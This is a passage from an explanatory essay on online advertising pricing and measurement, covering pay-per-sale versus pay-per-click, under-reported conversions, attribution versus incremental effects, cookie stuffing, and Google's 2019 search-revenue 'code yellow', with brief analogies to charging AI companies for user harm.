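| Advertiser reports every sale | 10% | 100 | $6 | $600 |
| Advertiser starts reporting half | 10% | 50 | $6 | $300 |
| Platform's prediction catches up | 5% | 50 | $12 | $600 |
| Advertiser cuts its reports to a quarter | 5% | 25 | $12 | $300 |

The advertiser can afford $12 per reported sale in the third row because each report represents two real sales, together worth $20. Once the prediction adjusts to the lower reporting, under-reporting saves nothing, so the advertiser cuts its reports again. Zhang and colleagues show that no stable level of reporting exists. The platform's revenue falls towards zero, and the auction goes to whichever advertiser names the largest number, with each equally likely to win.

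A real platform would surely step in before that point. After ten halvings, the shop would be reporting about one sale in a thousand and bidding more than $10,000 for it. Zhang and colleagues' result also depends on the prediction always lagging behind, whereas the method for single-action campaigns described above makes the advertiser pay later for what it hides. Together, the two papers suggest that CPA can work if the platform corrects its estimates quickly and watches advertisers closely, which costs money and is difficult with many thousands of them.

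Suppose the same advertiser uses conversion-optimised bidding. If it reports every sale and bids $10, the platform values its bid at $10 × 10% = $1 per click, so it beats the rival and pays 60 cents a click. If it reports half its sales, the platform predicts a 5 per cent conversion rate and values the same bid at 50 cents. The rival then wins, and the advertiser loses clicks that would have earned it a profit of 40 cents each. It could win again by raising its bid to $20, since $20 × 5% is also $1, and it would pay the same 60 cents a click.

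Under-reporting therefore gains the advertiser nothing, because the bill is no longer calculated from the number of reported sales. Reporting imaginary sales doesn't help either, since an advertiser that counted each sale twice and kept its bid at $10 would be offering up to $2 for clicks worth $1. In the model, other strategies work as well as honesty, as long as the share of sales reported, multiplied by the bid, equals what a sale is worth. But reporting every sale and bidding its true value is simplest, because the advertiser needs only one set of figures.

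Agarwal and colleagues had made a similar point about Google's tools for turning a target price per sale into bids for clicks, where the advertiser has to honour its click bids whatever sales its site reports. Zhang and colleagues credit Facebook with introducing conversion-optimised billing, though Google's 2007 tool already had the same structure. They say that Google, Meta, TikTok and the Chinese shopping site Taobao all use it, and that platforms now often restrict or ban paying per sale (CPA). The idea for their paper arose during Zhang's internship at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and so has an interest in the method.

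#### What the platform gives up

Conversion-optimised bidding doesn't always earn the platform more than plain click pricing. Suppose a shoe shop and an umbrella shop each make $10 on a sale, and half the viewers are runners while the other half walk to work. Among runners who click, 15 per cent buy the shoes and 5 per cent buy the umbrella. These rates are reversed for the walkers.

Under plain CPC, neither shop knows who is looking, so each bids its average value of $1 a click and the platform earns $1. With conversion-optimised bidding, the platform recognises a runner, sets the shoe shop's bid at $1.50 and the umbrella shop's at 50 cents, and shows the shoe ad. The click is now worth $1.50 instead of an average of $1, but the shoe shop pays only the 50 cents needed to beat the umbrella shop, so better matching has halved the platform's income.

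Zhang and colleagues compare this with rolling two dice. The higher of the two averages about 4.47 and the lower about 2.53, against 3.5 for a single die. Advertisers and the platform together benefit from the higher value, but in a two-bidder auction the price depends on the lower one.

The platform recovers its income if the better deal attracts more advertisers. When a second shoe shop and a second umbrella shop join, each click sells for $1.50. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that platforms should use conversion-optimised bidding when advertisers have good alternatives, and may earn more from plain CPC when they do not. They also warn that a platform that compares the two methods over a short period, with the same advertisers in both groups, will find that CPC earns more but will not count the advertisers who later leave.

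### Who prefers to pay by the sale

Even if every advertiser reported honestly, platforms might not like which advertisers chose to pay per click and which chose to pay per sale. In *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction* (Edelman and Lee, 2008), each advertiser could choose either option. Those with the most productive sites preferred to pay per click, and those with poorer sites preferred to pay per sale.

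Shops that convert more visitors than average choose to pay per click, and those that convert fewer choose to pay per sale, because the platform doesn't know each shop's conversion rate. Suppose it offers clicks at $1 or sales at $10, based on a correct average of 10 per cent. A shop that sells to 15 per cent of its visitors would pay $1,000 for 1,000 clicks or $1,500 for the 150 sales, so it chooses clicks. One that sells to 5 per cent would pay $1,000 or $500, so it chooses sales. At these fixed prices the platform would earn less by offering the choice, but Edelman and Lee find that in an auction it can earn at least as much from offering both as from offering either alone.

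*Incentive Problems in Performance-Based Online Advertising Pricing* (Hu, Shin and Tang, 2016) describes a different kind of sorting. Its model supports the main argument for paying by results, since CPA gives publishers a stronger reason than CPC to do things that lead to purchases. But the winning advertiser also tends to have a lower profit margin under CPA than under CPC.

Delayed purchases can produce this effect. Suppose shop X earns $30 on each sale and all its customers buy online at once. Shop Y earns $20, but half its customers buy later in a physical shop, where nobody links the sale to the advertisement. X can afford $30 per recorded sale. Y can afford $40, because each recorded sale comes with an unrecorded one. Y wins the space although it earns less per sale, and it pays for only half the sales the advertisement produced. Hu and colleagues find that publishers and advertisers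 have conflicting interests over the two methods, and that each side's preference depends on these delayed sales, on how uncertain the product's market is and on how much advertisers dislike risk.

#### The effect on shop prices

Paying per sale also gives advertisers a reason to charge customers more, as Dellarocas (2009) shows in *The Impact of Performance-Based Advertising on the Prices of Advertised Goods*. A fee for each sale adds to the cost of every item sold, so the shop raises its price. A flat fee for the ad space doesn't vary with sales, so it doesn't change the shop's most profitable price.

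Suppose a shop buys shoes at $20 a pair. An advertisement would bring it 100 buyers at a price of zero, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The shop sets the price that maximises its profit after paying the publisher.

| | Flat fee of $800 | $20 per sale | $40 per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the shoes | $60 | $70 | $80 |
| Buyers | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Shop's profit after advertising | $800 | $900 | $400 |
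| Publisher's income | $800 | $600 | $800 |

At $60 a pair, a charge of $20 per sale would have brought the publisher the same $800 as the flat fee. But the shop raises its price to $70 and sells fewer shoes, so the publisher gets only $600. The publisher can get back to $800 only by doubling its charge, which makes the shoes even more expensive and halves the shop's profit. In the published version of the paper, *Double Marginalization in Performance-Based Advertising*, Dellarocas treats this as a case of an old problem in economics, in which two firms in a supply chain each add a margin and together earn less than they could.

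In Dellarocas's model, competition for advertising space pushes prices up further, because a shop that earns more on each sale can bid more for each sale, and rivals respond by raising their own prices. Paying per click has the same effect, but only where some people know the price before they click. Dellarocas suggests that platforms could correct this by considering the product's price when they rank advertisements. The analysis assumes that advertisers report their sales honestly, so the higher prices it predicts would remain even if the problem of counting sales were solved.

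### Back to the impression

On 2 November 2023 Google announced a change to AdSense, the programme through which it places advertisements on other people's sites. It would stop mainly paying site owners by the click and pay them by the impression instead. AdSense had worked in much the same way for twenty years. Payment in online advertising has therefore not moved steadily from impressions to clicks to sales, even though each metric is closer than the last to what the advertiser wants.

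In *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, Google's vice president for advertising, Dan Taylor (2023), described payment by impression as the standard for display advertising and said the change to AdSense would let publishers compare Google's fees with those of other companies. Google Ads would keep an average of 15 cents of each dollar an advertiser spent, and the publisher would get 80 per cent of the remaining 85 cents, or 68 cents. Publishers already received that share, and Taylor expected their earnings to stay the same.

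Nothing changed for advertisers, who went on paying for clicks or conversions. AdExchanger's *Google AdSense Changes Publisher Payouts; The Costs (And Gains) Of Generative AI* pointed out that Google now had to make sure it still earned its fee. Suppose Google expects 100,000 showings to bring 500 clicks at 80 cents each, or $400 in all, and pays the site $272. It expects to keep $128, but if only 400 people click, it collects $320 and keeps $48. Google now bears the risk that viewers ignore an advertisement, instead of the site's owner, and can spread that risk over millions of pages.

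The change also gives dishonest site owners an incentive to fake page views instead of clicks, though Taylor did not give fraud as a reason for making it.

Industry-wide figures show no steady move towards paying for sales either. In 2014, US advertisers spent 66 per cent of their online budgets under performance pricing, which includes paying for clicks as well as sales, and 33 per cent under CPM, according to INside Performance Marketing's *Two-Thirds of US Ad Earnings Come from Performance-Based Models* (2015). IAB (2019) reported a slight shift towards CPM in 2018, though performance pricing was still more common.

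More recent figures give only a rough idea of billing. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts online advertising revenue in the United States at $294.6 billion in 2025. Search, which most people in the trade associate with paying per click, brought in $114.2 billion of that, or 38.8 per cent. IAB defines paid search listings as links for which the marketer pays only when someone clicks. But search grew by 11 per cent in the year, while video advertising, which sellers often price by the impression, grew by 25.4 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports both clicks and impressions. In 2024, paid clicks on Google's search pages rose 5 per cent, and impressions on partner sites fell 11 per cent.

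The old split between impression and performance pricing is now a weaker guide to what advertisers are trying to achieve. Meta bills app-install campaigns by the impression, so a table that sorts revenue by billing method would put them in the same column as brand advertising.

Payment per sale is most likely to work where the company selling the advertisement also runs the shop. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which can see purchases on its own site, so advertisers cannot hide them. In their model, CPA and conversion-optimised bidding then give everyone the same result. Advertising that draws on retailers' sales data reached $63.4 billion in 2025, up 18 per cent from the year before, according to IAB. Those retailers know whether a sale took place, but not whether it would have happened without the advertisement.

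### Who should hold the count

Conversion-optimised bidding copes with under-reporting of sales by charging advertisers for clicks, which the platform counts. The sales that an advertiser reports only guide its own campaign.

This leaves the platform some room to cheat by predicting too many conversions for every advertiser, which would raise bids per click and earn it more from the same clicks. An advertiser can catch this by dividing its bill by the sales in its own accounts, and then lower its bid or spend its money elsewhere. The arrangement therefore depends on a buyer who knows how many sales it really made and cares about that number.

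An AI company that owed a harm charge would be in the same position as the advertiser in Google's trial, but the solution used in advertising would be hard to copy. A shop reports its sales because it wants the platform to find more buyers, whereas an AI company that reported more harm would get a larger bill. The count would have to come from someone who doesn't owe the charge, such as an auditor with access to the conversation logs, or the company would have to lose more by hiding a case than by reporting it.

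Charging different rates for different harms would add the problem of skewed bidding. If a company owed $1,000 for each conversation it recorded as a crisis and $10 for each it recorded as a complaint, it would have a reason to record crises as complaints, which it could do without changing the total number of cases.

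## Tracked responses that the advertising did not cause

Under-reporting of sales by advertisers undermines payment per sale. Even if every advertiser reported honestly, the platform would know how many people clicked on an advertisement and later bought something, but not how many of them would have bought without it.

### How a platform links a sale to an advertisement

Tracking matches records of purchases to records of clicks. When someone clicks on a shoe advertisement, the platform stores an identifier for that person, either in a cookie (a small file that a website leaves in the browser) or through the account the person is logged in to. The shop's order confirmation page contains code from the platform, known as a pixel, which sends the platform a record of each purchase. The platform then looks for a matching click.

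An attribution rule then determines which advertisement gets credit for the sale. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) describes the usual rule as last-click attribution, which credits the last advertisement the buyer clicked within a window of, for example, seven days. Suppose a runner clicks on a shoe advertisement on Instagram on Monday. On Thursday the runner types the shop's name into Google, clicks on the paid link and buys. The search advertisement gets all the credit, although the runner was already looking for the shop.

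Attribution only divides credit among advertisements, and does not separate out sales that would have happened without any of them. The incremental effect is the number of sales with the advertising minus the number there would have been without it, and it can be far smaller than the number of tracked sales. In this invented comparison, the shop makes $40 on each sale before paying for advertising.

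| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tracked sales | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost per tracked sale | $10 | $25 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | 800 | 100 |
| Sales the campaign caused | 200 | 300 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $50 | $33 |
| Profit the campaign added | −$2,000 | $2,000 |

A shop that trusts its tracking will move money from campaign B, which makes money, to campaign A, which loses it. A count of harm among an AI product's users would likewise not show how much of the harm the product caused.

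### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

The online marketplace eBay used to pay search engines for advertisements on searches for its own name. In March 2012 it stopped doing so on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continued on Google, which served as a comparison. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that clicks on eBay's free link in the search results replaced 99.5 per cent of the lost advertisement clicks. Anyone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site, and these advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

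Searches for products were a harder case, since a person looking for a guitar might not think of eBay. For about two months eBay switched off its product advertisements in randomly chosen American regions. Sales were 0.66 per cent higher in the regions where the advertisements kept running, a difference too small to tell from chance, and eBay lost about 63 cents on each dollar it spent. Conventional estimates had put the return at well over 1,000 per cent because they relied on sales rising with clicks, but both rise when people want to buy something. New and occasional customers did respond to the advertisements, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have come anyway.

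Few companies are as well known as eBay, so these results probably overstate how much a small shop on the fifth page of the free results wastes on advertising.

### How large the gap is elsewhere

Facebook lets advertisers run a similar experiment on individual people, known as a holdout test. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, describe how it works:

1. Facebook randomly assigns the people an advertiser wants to reach to a test group or a control group, typically 90 per cent and 10 per cent.
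2. The advertisement enters auctions for people in both groups.
3. If it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up instead.
4. Facebook compares purchases in the two groups, whether or not people clicked.

Suppose 9,450 of 900,000 people in the test group buy the shoes, and 1,000 of 100,000 in the control group do. Without the advertisement, the test group would have bought about 9,000 pairs, so the campaign caused about 450 sales, a lift of 5 per cent.

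Advertisers who don't want to withhold advertisements often try to estimate the lift by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. These groups differ in other ways, because Facebook favours showing it to people it expects to respond, and heavy users of the site see more advertisements and tend to shop more online. Statistical methods try to correct for such differences, and Gordon and his co-authors checked them against experiments that measured the true lift. The first study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), used 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million observations. In half of the experiments, every method was wrong by a factor of three.

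*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020 and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's prediction of whether the person would convert. One method matched people who saw the advertisement with similar people who didn't. The other used machine learning to predict who would see the advertisement and who would buy.

| Median lift for | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
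|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Few advertisers have anything like this much data, so they are unlikely to do better.

Last-click counts were more accurate on Facebook. In 2,226 experimental results from the same period, Gordon and colleagues found that the seven-day count was on average a third higher than the number of conversions the advertising caused. It was about a fifth too high for online retailers and double the true figure for travel companies. They suggest that clicks are better evidence of an advertisement's effect on social media, where people come to browse. Someone who stops scrolling to click on a shoe advertisement and then buys the shoes may well have bought them because of it, whereas someone who searches for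 shoes, clicks on the first result and buys had probably already decided to buy shoes.

Tracking can also credit advertising with too many responses when the advertiser is a social media company. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026), Li, Yuan and colleagues, all TikTok employees, compared the new users that TikTok's tracking credited to its paid advertising with the number that the advertising brought in, as measured by 18 rounds of experiments. In the eight results they show, the tracked number was 179 to 334 per cent too high, so the advertising had caused only 23 to 36 per cent of the sign-ups credited to it. TikTok now uses its experiments to correct the daily counts. The share of credited users who would have joined anyway has since fallen by about 15 percentage points, although Li and colleagues don't establish that the correction was responsible.

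Tracking can also miss sales that an advertisement did cause. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, models people who discover a product on a video app but buy it from a large marketplace they trust more. If 30 per cent of them do this and the marketplace shares no data, the app gets credit for only 70 per cent of the sales it caused. The advertiser then cuts the app's budget to 0.7 raised to the power 1/(1 − β) of the right amount, where β measures how quickly extra advertising loses its effect. With β at 0.5, the app gets 49 per cent of the right budget. The model contains no data, and Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, which runs holdout tests for advertisers. But it suggests that an advertiser can't correct its tracking by discounting every count at a standard rate, because some counts are too low.

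### Earning credit without persuading anyone

A platform that optimises for conversions has a reason to show advertisements to people who were going to buy anyway. Suppose a regular customer has a 20 per cent chance of buying shoes this week without an advertisement and a 21 per cent chance with one. For a stranger the chances are 2 per cent and 5 per cent. If the shop bids $100 per sale, conversion-optimised bidding values a click from the regular at $21 and one from the stranger at $5, assuming both would click. But the advertisement raises the regular's chance of buying by only one percentage point and the stranger's by three, so the shop should prefer to advertise to the stranger.

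Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, ran an experiment with 208,538 people in a retargeting campaign, which shows advertisements to people who have already shown interest in the advertiser. Under its contract, the platform was rewarded for finding buyers, and it targeted the people most likely to buy. Frick and colleagues found no evidence that the advertisements worked better on those people, and estimated that the platform's targeting reduced the advertiser's profit. The platform did not have to cheat to cause this loss, because its interests differed from the advertiser's. They would have wanted the same audience if the people most likely to buy had also been the easiest to persuade.

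An affiliate is a website or person that recommends a shop's products through a special link and earns a commission on the resulting sales. The link leaves a cookie in the visitor's browser, and the shop pays the last affiliate to leave one before the purchase. In cookie stuffing, an affiliate plants the cookie without a genuine click, for instance through hidden code on a popular page. Suppose 100,000 people load such a page, and one in 500 of them was already going to buy an $80 pair of shoes from the shop that week. At a commission of 5 per cent, the affiliate collects $4 on each of 200 sales, or $800, for advertising that nobody saw. Cookie stuffing is most profitable at shops that need advertising least, because more of their customers come unprompted.

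PayPal owns Honey, a browser extension that looks for discount codes while people shop. An ongoing lawsuit from December 2024 alleges that Honey replaced YouTube creators' cookies with PayPal's own at the checkout, according to PPC Land's *PayPal fails to compel arbitration in Honey affiliate commission lawsuit*. The last-click rule would then pay Honey even if a creator had persuaded the viewer to buy. Make Influence's *The PayPal Honey Lawsuit* says the case differs from classic cookie stuffing because the plaintiffs accept that the shopper did click on something.

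The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because the creators had not shown that their contracts with the shops entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). They filed a fuller complaint in January 2026, and in June the judge let it proceed, finding their unfair competition claim plausible, according to Mealey's *Judge Refuses To Dismiss Class Suit Accusing PayPal Of 'Stealing' Commissions* (2026). No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. Honey's list of partner shops fell from about 35,000 to a low of just above 28,000 after affiliate networks took action against it.

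The dispute over the cookie only partly matters to the shop, which pays a commission whichever affiliate wins. The shop would need a holdout test to find out whether the creator or the discount code had brought in a sale it would otherwise have lost.

### When a shop can afford to find out

Randomly assigning who sees an ad separates the sales it caused from those that would have happened anyway, but the estimate may be too imprecise to use. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertising. Their representative retail campaign costs 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, a healthy return of 25 per cent requires the campaign to raise sales by 35 cents per person. That increase is hard to detect because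 the average customer spends $7 during the campaign with a standard deviation of $75, since most buy nothing and a few buy a great deal.

The chance difference between two groups of N people each is typically about

$75 × √(2/N)

With a million people in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 11 cents, so the test can clearly detect an effect of 35 cents. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error is 34 cents, about as large as the effect, and the test would miss this successful campaign 74 per cent of the time.

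Most advertisers want to know how much a campaign returned, as well as whether it had any effect. A campaign that returns 10 per cent differs from one that breaks even by only 2.8 cents of sales per person. That is 12.5 times smaller than 35 cents, and since chance differences shrink only with the square root of the group size, the test needs about 156 times as many people. A test that needed two million people would now need more than 300 million, close to the population of the United States. The real experiments reduced the noise by using customers' past purchases, but the median retail experiment would still have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even. Ten of the 25 experiments could reliably show whether the advertising had any effect, and three could tell a return of 50 per cent from breaking even. In the published version of their paper, *The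 Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) nevertheless regard randomised tests as progress, because the alternatives are biased as well as imprecise.

The bias in their example is large even with milder numbers than they use. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 of profit, the advertisement pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't see it, that difference is 60 times larger than the effect the advertiser is looking for.

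A test is most useful to a company that can reach millions of people and spends heavily on each one. When one of Lewis and Rao's retailers raised its spending from 11 to 39 cents per person between two campaigns, the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 to 15 percentage points. Lewis and Rao attribute the drop largely to the higher spending, and they caution that their findings may not apply to small firms or new products. If hardly anyone would buy a product without advertising, the effect of advertising should be easier to see.

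Holdout tests can have a low direct cost. Facebook doesn't charge advertisers for them and bears the difference between the winning bid and the runner-up's, which is usually small. The advertiser gives up the sales it might have made to the control group. A test also covers only one campaign on one platform over a few weeks, so it doesn't show what the same spending would have achieved elsewhere or how the campaign will perform next year.

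Platforms have begun to use a limited number of experiments to estimate the effects of many other campaigns. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on Meta's past experiments to predict how many conversions per dollar other campaigns had caused, using the campaigns' last-click counts among other data. The model explained 88 per cent of the variation between campaigns, compared with 19 per cent for the raw seven-day last-click count. When trained on only 50 experiments, it explained 37 per cent. The benefit was smaller when the model was used to decide whether a campaign had cleared a profit threshold. Its answer differed from the experiment's in 8 to 12 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for last-click attribution. Amazon uses a version of the method. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) explains that it combines experiments with ordinary data because experiments are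 unbiased but noisy, while models trained only on ordinary data are precise but may be wrong.

These methods leave the platform in charge of the measurement. A platform may not want advertisers to learn that some of their ads do nothing. A theoretical working paper summarised by the ARF, an advertising research body, shows how a platform could profit from discouraging experiments. An advertiser can check tracked sales against its own accounts, but on Facebook only the platform knows who was in the control group. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its testing system had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year.

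## What outcome-based advertising did to the people who saw the ads

A shop can use a holdout test to find out whether its advertisement sold more shoes, but nobody in the auction learns whether the buyers were glad they bought them, or glad they spent the hour on Instagram that led to the purchase. Advertising had come to track the advertiser's outcome, and viewers benefited only when that outcome was also good for them.

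Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment covering 3.3 million American users, in which a search engine made its advertisements less prominent for some of them. Those people then used the search engine less than people who kept the normal page, so users seem to have found the normal level of advertising useful on balance. The normal page also sent 10 per cent more traffic to the newest tenth of websites, which are hard for a search engine to find out about in other ways.

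### Why the reward for volume survived

A search engine's advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = searches × ads per search × click-through rate × price per click

Suppose a search engine handles a million searches a day and shows two advertisements for each. Five per cent of showings lead to a click, and five per cent of clicks lead to a sale. The prices below are hypothetical and give every billing method the same starting revenue.

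| Billing | Now | With 10% more searches |
|---|---|---|
| CPM, $25 per thousand | 2,000,000 showings, $50,000 | 2,200,000 showings, $55,000 |
| CPC, 50 cents | 100,000 clicks, $50,000 | 110,000 clicks, $55,000 |
| CPA, $10 | 5,000 sales, $50,000 | 5,500 sales, $55,000 |

A search engine earns 10 per cent more money from 10 per cent more use, whether it bills by impression or by click. The change from impressions to clicks gave it a new reason to care about the click-through rate but did not change its reward for increasing use.

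The table assumes that the extra searches resemble the existing ones. They may be worth less, because advertisers' budgets don't grow just because there is more ad space, and because people who search out of boredom rarely buy anything. A platform paid by CPM still earns money from bored searches, unlike one paid by CPA. Paying by results therefore makes a platform more selective about which use it wants. A platform that bills by the click will most want searches by people who are about to spend money, and it will still want as many of those as it can get.

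### Google's code yellow

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising business, and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention, over search revenue. In an email that the US Justice Department later used as evidence in its antitrust case against Google (Fisher and Dischler, 2019, *Search revenue code yellow*), Dischler warned that the quarter was likely to end well behind plan. He attributed this to people searching less than Google had forecast, especially on desktop, to slight delays in new features meant to raise revenue, and to lower spending by some advertisers, in finance and cars for example. He asked the teams behind the search engine and the Chrome browser to find out why searches were down. He also asked recipients not to pass the email on, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry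 about revenue.

Managers on the search side had been arguing about this for days in an email thread headed "Getting ridiculous". Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The advertising team was responsible for the price of the widgets and the search team for the quantity, and the advertising team felt that search wasn't doing enough about quantity. Fox thought the search team was right not to aim for revenue. He wrote that the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

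Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering for Google's search, explained why a target for the number of searches was awkward. One draft goal for 2019 was to raise commercial queries by 2 per cent, but Thakur's team was also trying to help people finish what they came to do in fewer steps. A person who finds the right shoes on the first search doesn't search again. Thakur expected efficiency to increase searches eventually, as satisfied people came back more often, but it could reduce them in the short term. Thakur said the team could not tune precisely for queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". Google took the growth figure out of its company-wide goals, though the reason Thakur gave was a colleague's fear that the number would leak and investors would expect Google to reach it.

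Ben Gomes, the head of search, agreed with Thakur that the team was "getting too close to the money". Gomes (2019) was happy for search staff to investigate why people were searching less, but not for them to help recover lost revenue. He added, "I am getting concerned that growth is all we are thinking about."

The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when revenue had met its targets. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering". RPM is revenue per thousand searches, which combines the other three numbers in the formula. The number of searches had not recovered, and Raghavan told Gomes that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Google could also raise prices. At the trial of Alphabet's search business, Dischler agreed that launches that raised the typical advertiser's price by 5 per cent had usually increased revenue.

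Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, saying that Google could easily get more searches in the short term by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements (The Star, *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*). A person whose misspelled search fails has to search again. Gomes also wrote that using queries to decide which features to launch would have "a subtly bad effect" even if Google ruled out the obviously bad ideas. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once deliberately gave some people worse results as a test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects what staff at 15 online platforms have learned from long experiments, reports that these people put more effort into rewording their searches and then gradually came back less often.

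Gomes never sent the reply, and testified that Google would never have done those things. He and Raghavan settled on a different measure of growth, "semantic user needs", which counts a run of similar searches as one. A search for "costume" followed by one for "Halloween costume" counts once, so making people search twice doesn't raise the measure. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes explains that it should rise when people bring more kinds of question to Google, even if the number of searches falls. The new measure was better for users than the old one, but it still measured how much people used Google.

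#### The request to Chrome

The next quarter, on 3 May 2019, Dischler (2019) wrote to Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, that Google was short of searches again. Dischler thought the best chance of meeting the quarter's target was to get more searches quickly from the browser. Dischler asked whether Chrome could, for instance, add space around the search box on a new tab to make it stand out, and whether to reconsider undoing a change to the address bar that had been live for seven months. Sabharwal had already written that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users, and had offered other changes that would bring in more searches. The thread ends with the question still open.

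Sabharwal made another remark that is more telling than the request. He said that if Google had known how many searches the address-bar change would lose, it would probably not have launched the change until it had other launches to make up for them. Users would have waited longer for an improvement without any way of noticing the delay, even though nobody had proposed making the product worse.

#### Google's defence

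Google's spokesman, Peter Schottenfels, said at the time of the trial that neither its advertising systems nor the ads on a page affect the ordinary search results, and Gomes said the same in court. No advertiser can pay to move up those results, which is what Google means by separating the two sides of the business. Gomes said the "too close to the money" email came from a frustrating moment at six in the morning. He also testified that the advertising team wanted to keep users for the long run too, so the two teams' incentives did not differ. People search more when the answers are good, so Google also had a reason to want more searches that did not involve tricking anyone. Google's *Key takeaways from the Search trial* adds that the company bet on mobile search in 2007, when few searches came from phones.

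The emails support part of this. Gomes, Thakur and Fox all resisted, the search team got a better measure, and none of the exhibits shows anyone making search results worse to raise the number of searches. But Google billed by the click throughout, and a shortage of searches still set off an emergency in which the advertising side asked the search and browser teams to increase usage.

### When fewer ads earned more

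The best evidence for Google's claim about the long run came from its own advertising staff. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied "ads blindness", people's tendency to stop clicking on ads after seeing too many bad ones, and its opposite, "sightedness". They found that both depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked on.

An ordinary experiment can't measure this well. If Google shows one group more advertisements than another, the groups click at different rates partly because their pages differ and partly because their habits have changed. The change in habits is the smaller effect, and day-to-day shifts in the larger one can hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they separated the two:

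1. Both groups see the same page for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, the test group sees the changed page and the control group sees the usual one.
3. Both groups see the same page again. Since the pages no longer differ, any remaining gap in clicking comes from what the test group learned in those three months.

This method gives no answer until the end of the experiment, so the researchers added another group. Each day, Google drew a new set of people who normally saw the usual page and showed them the changed page for that day only. They saw the same page as the long-term test group but had different histories, so comparing the two groups each day let the researchers track changes in habits during the experiment.

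In ten experiments that altered the number or ranking of advertisements, habits shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along a curve of this form:

change in clicking after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual change and k is its speed, which was about the same in all ten. As an invented example, suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 6 per cent on the first day, but people eventually click 8 per cent less, with half of that drop arriving in 30 days.

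| Length of test | Drop in clicking so far | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +6.0% |
| 2 weeks | 2.2% | +3.7% |
| 30 days | 4% | +1.8% |
| 90 days | 7% | −1.4% |
| Eventually | 8% | −2.5% |

A company that tests for two weeks would launch this change and lose money on it.

Three months is too long to wait before every launch, so the team trained models to predict L from things it could measure early, mainly the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Each completed study supplied only one data point, so the team kept the models simple to avoid fitting them to chance. The models predicted the effects of many changes to the advertising system, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. Google then judged new changes partly by their predicted long-term effect. In 2011 it changed its auction formula to give more weight to whether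 people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on mobile searches by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

Google showed people fewer advertisements because it looked further ahead, and charging by the click probably helped. When sites that sold banners by the showing wore out their viewers, they shared the loss with rival sites. Google lost revenue as soon as people stopped clicking, and it handled so many searches that it could not leave the loss to other companies.

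But the study counts a viewer's annoyance only when it affects clicks. An advertisement for something people buy and later regret lowers L only if they learn to avoid advertisements as a result. The restraint also did not last in every respect. Fox made his remark about 2.5 screens of advertisements on a phone in 2019, four years after the paper appeared, and Gomes agreed in court that Google had at some point raised the maximum number of advertisements above the results from three to four.

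Three months may also be too short elsewhere. Sigerson and colleagues reported that at the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more advertisements was in some cases more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used the service less at each higher level of advertising. At the three highest levels, their use was still falling when the test ended.

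### Facebook users barely react to ads

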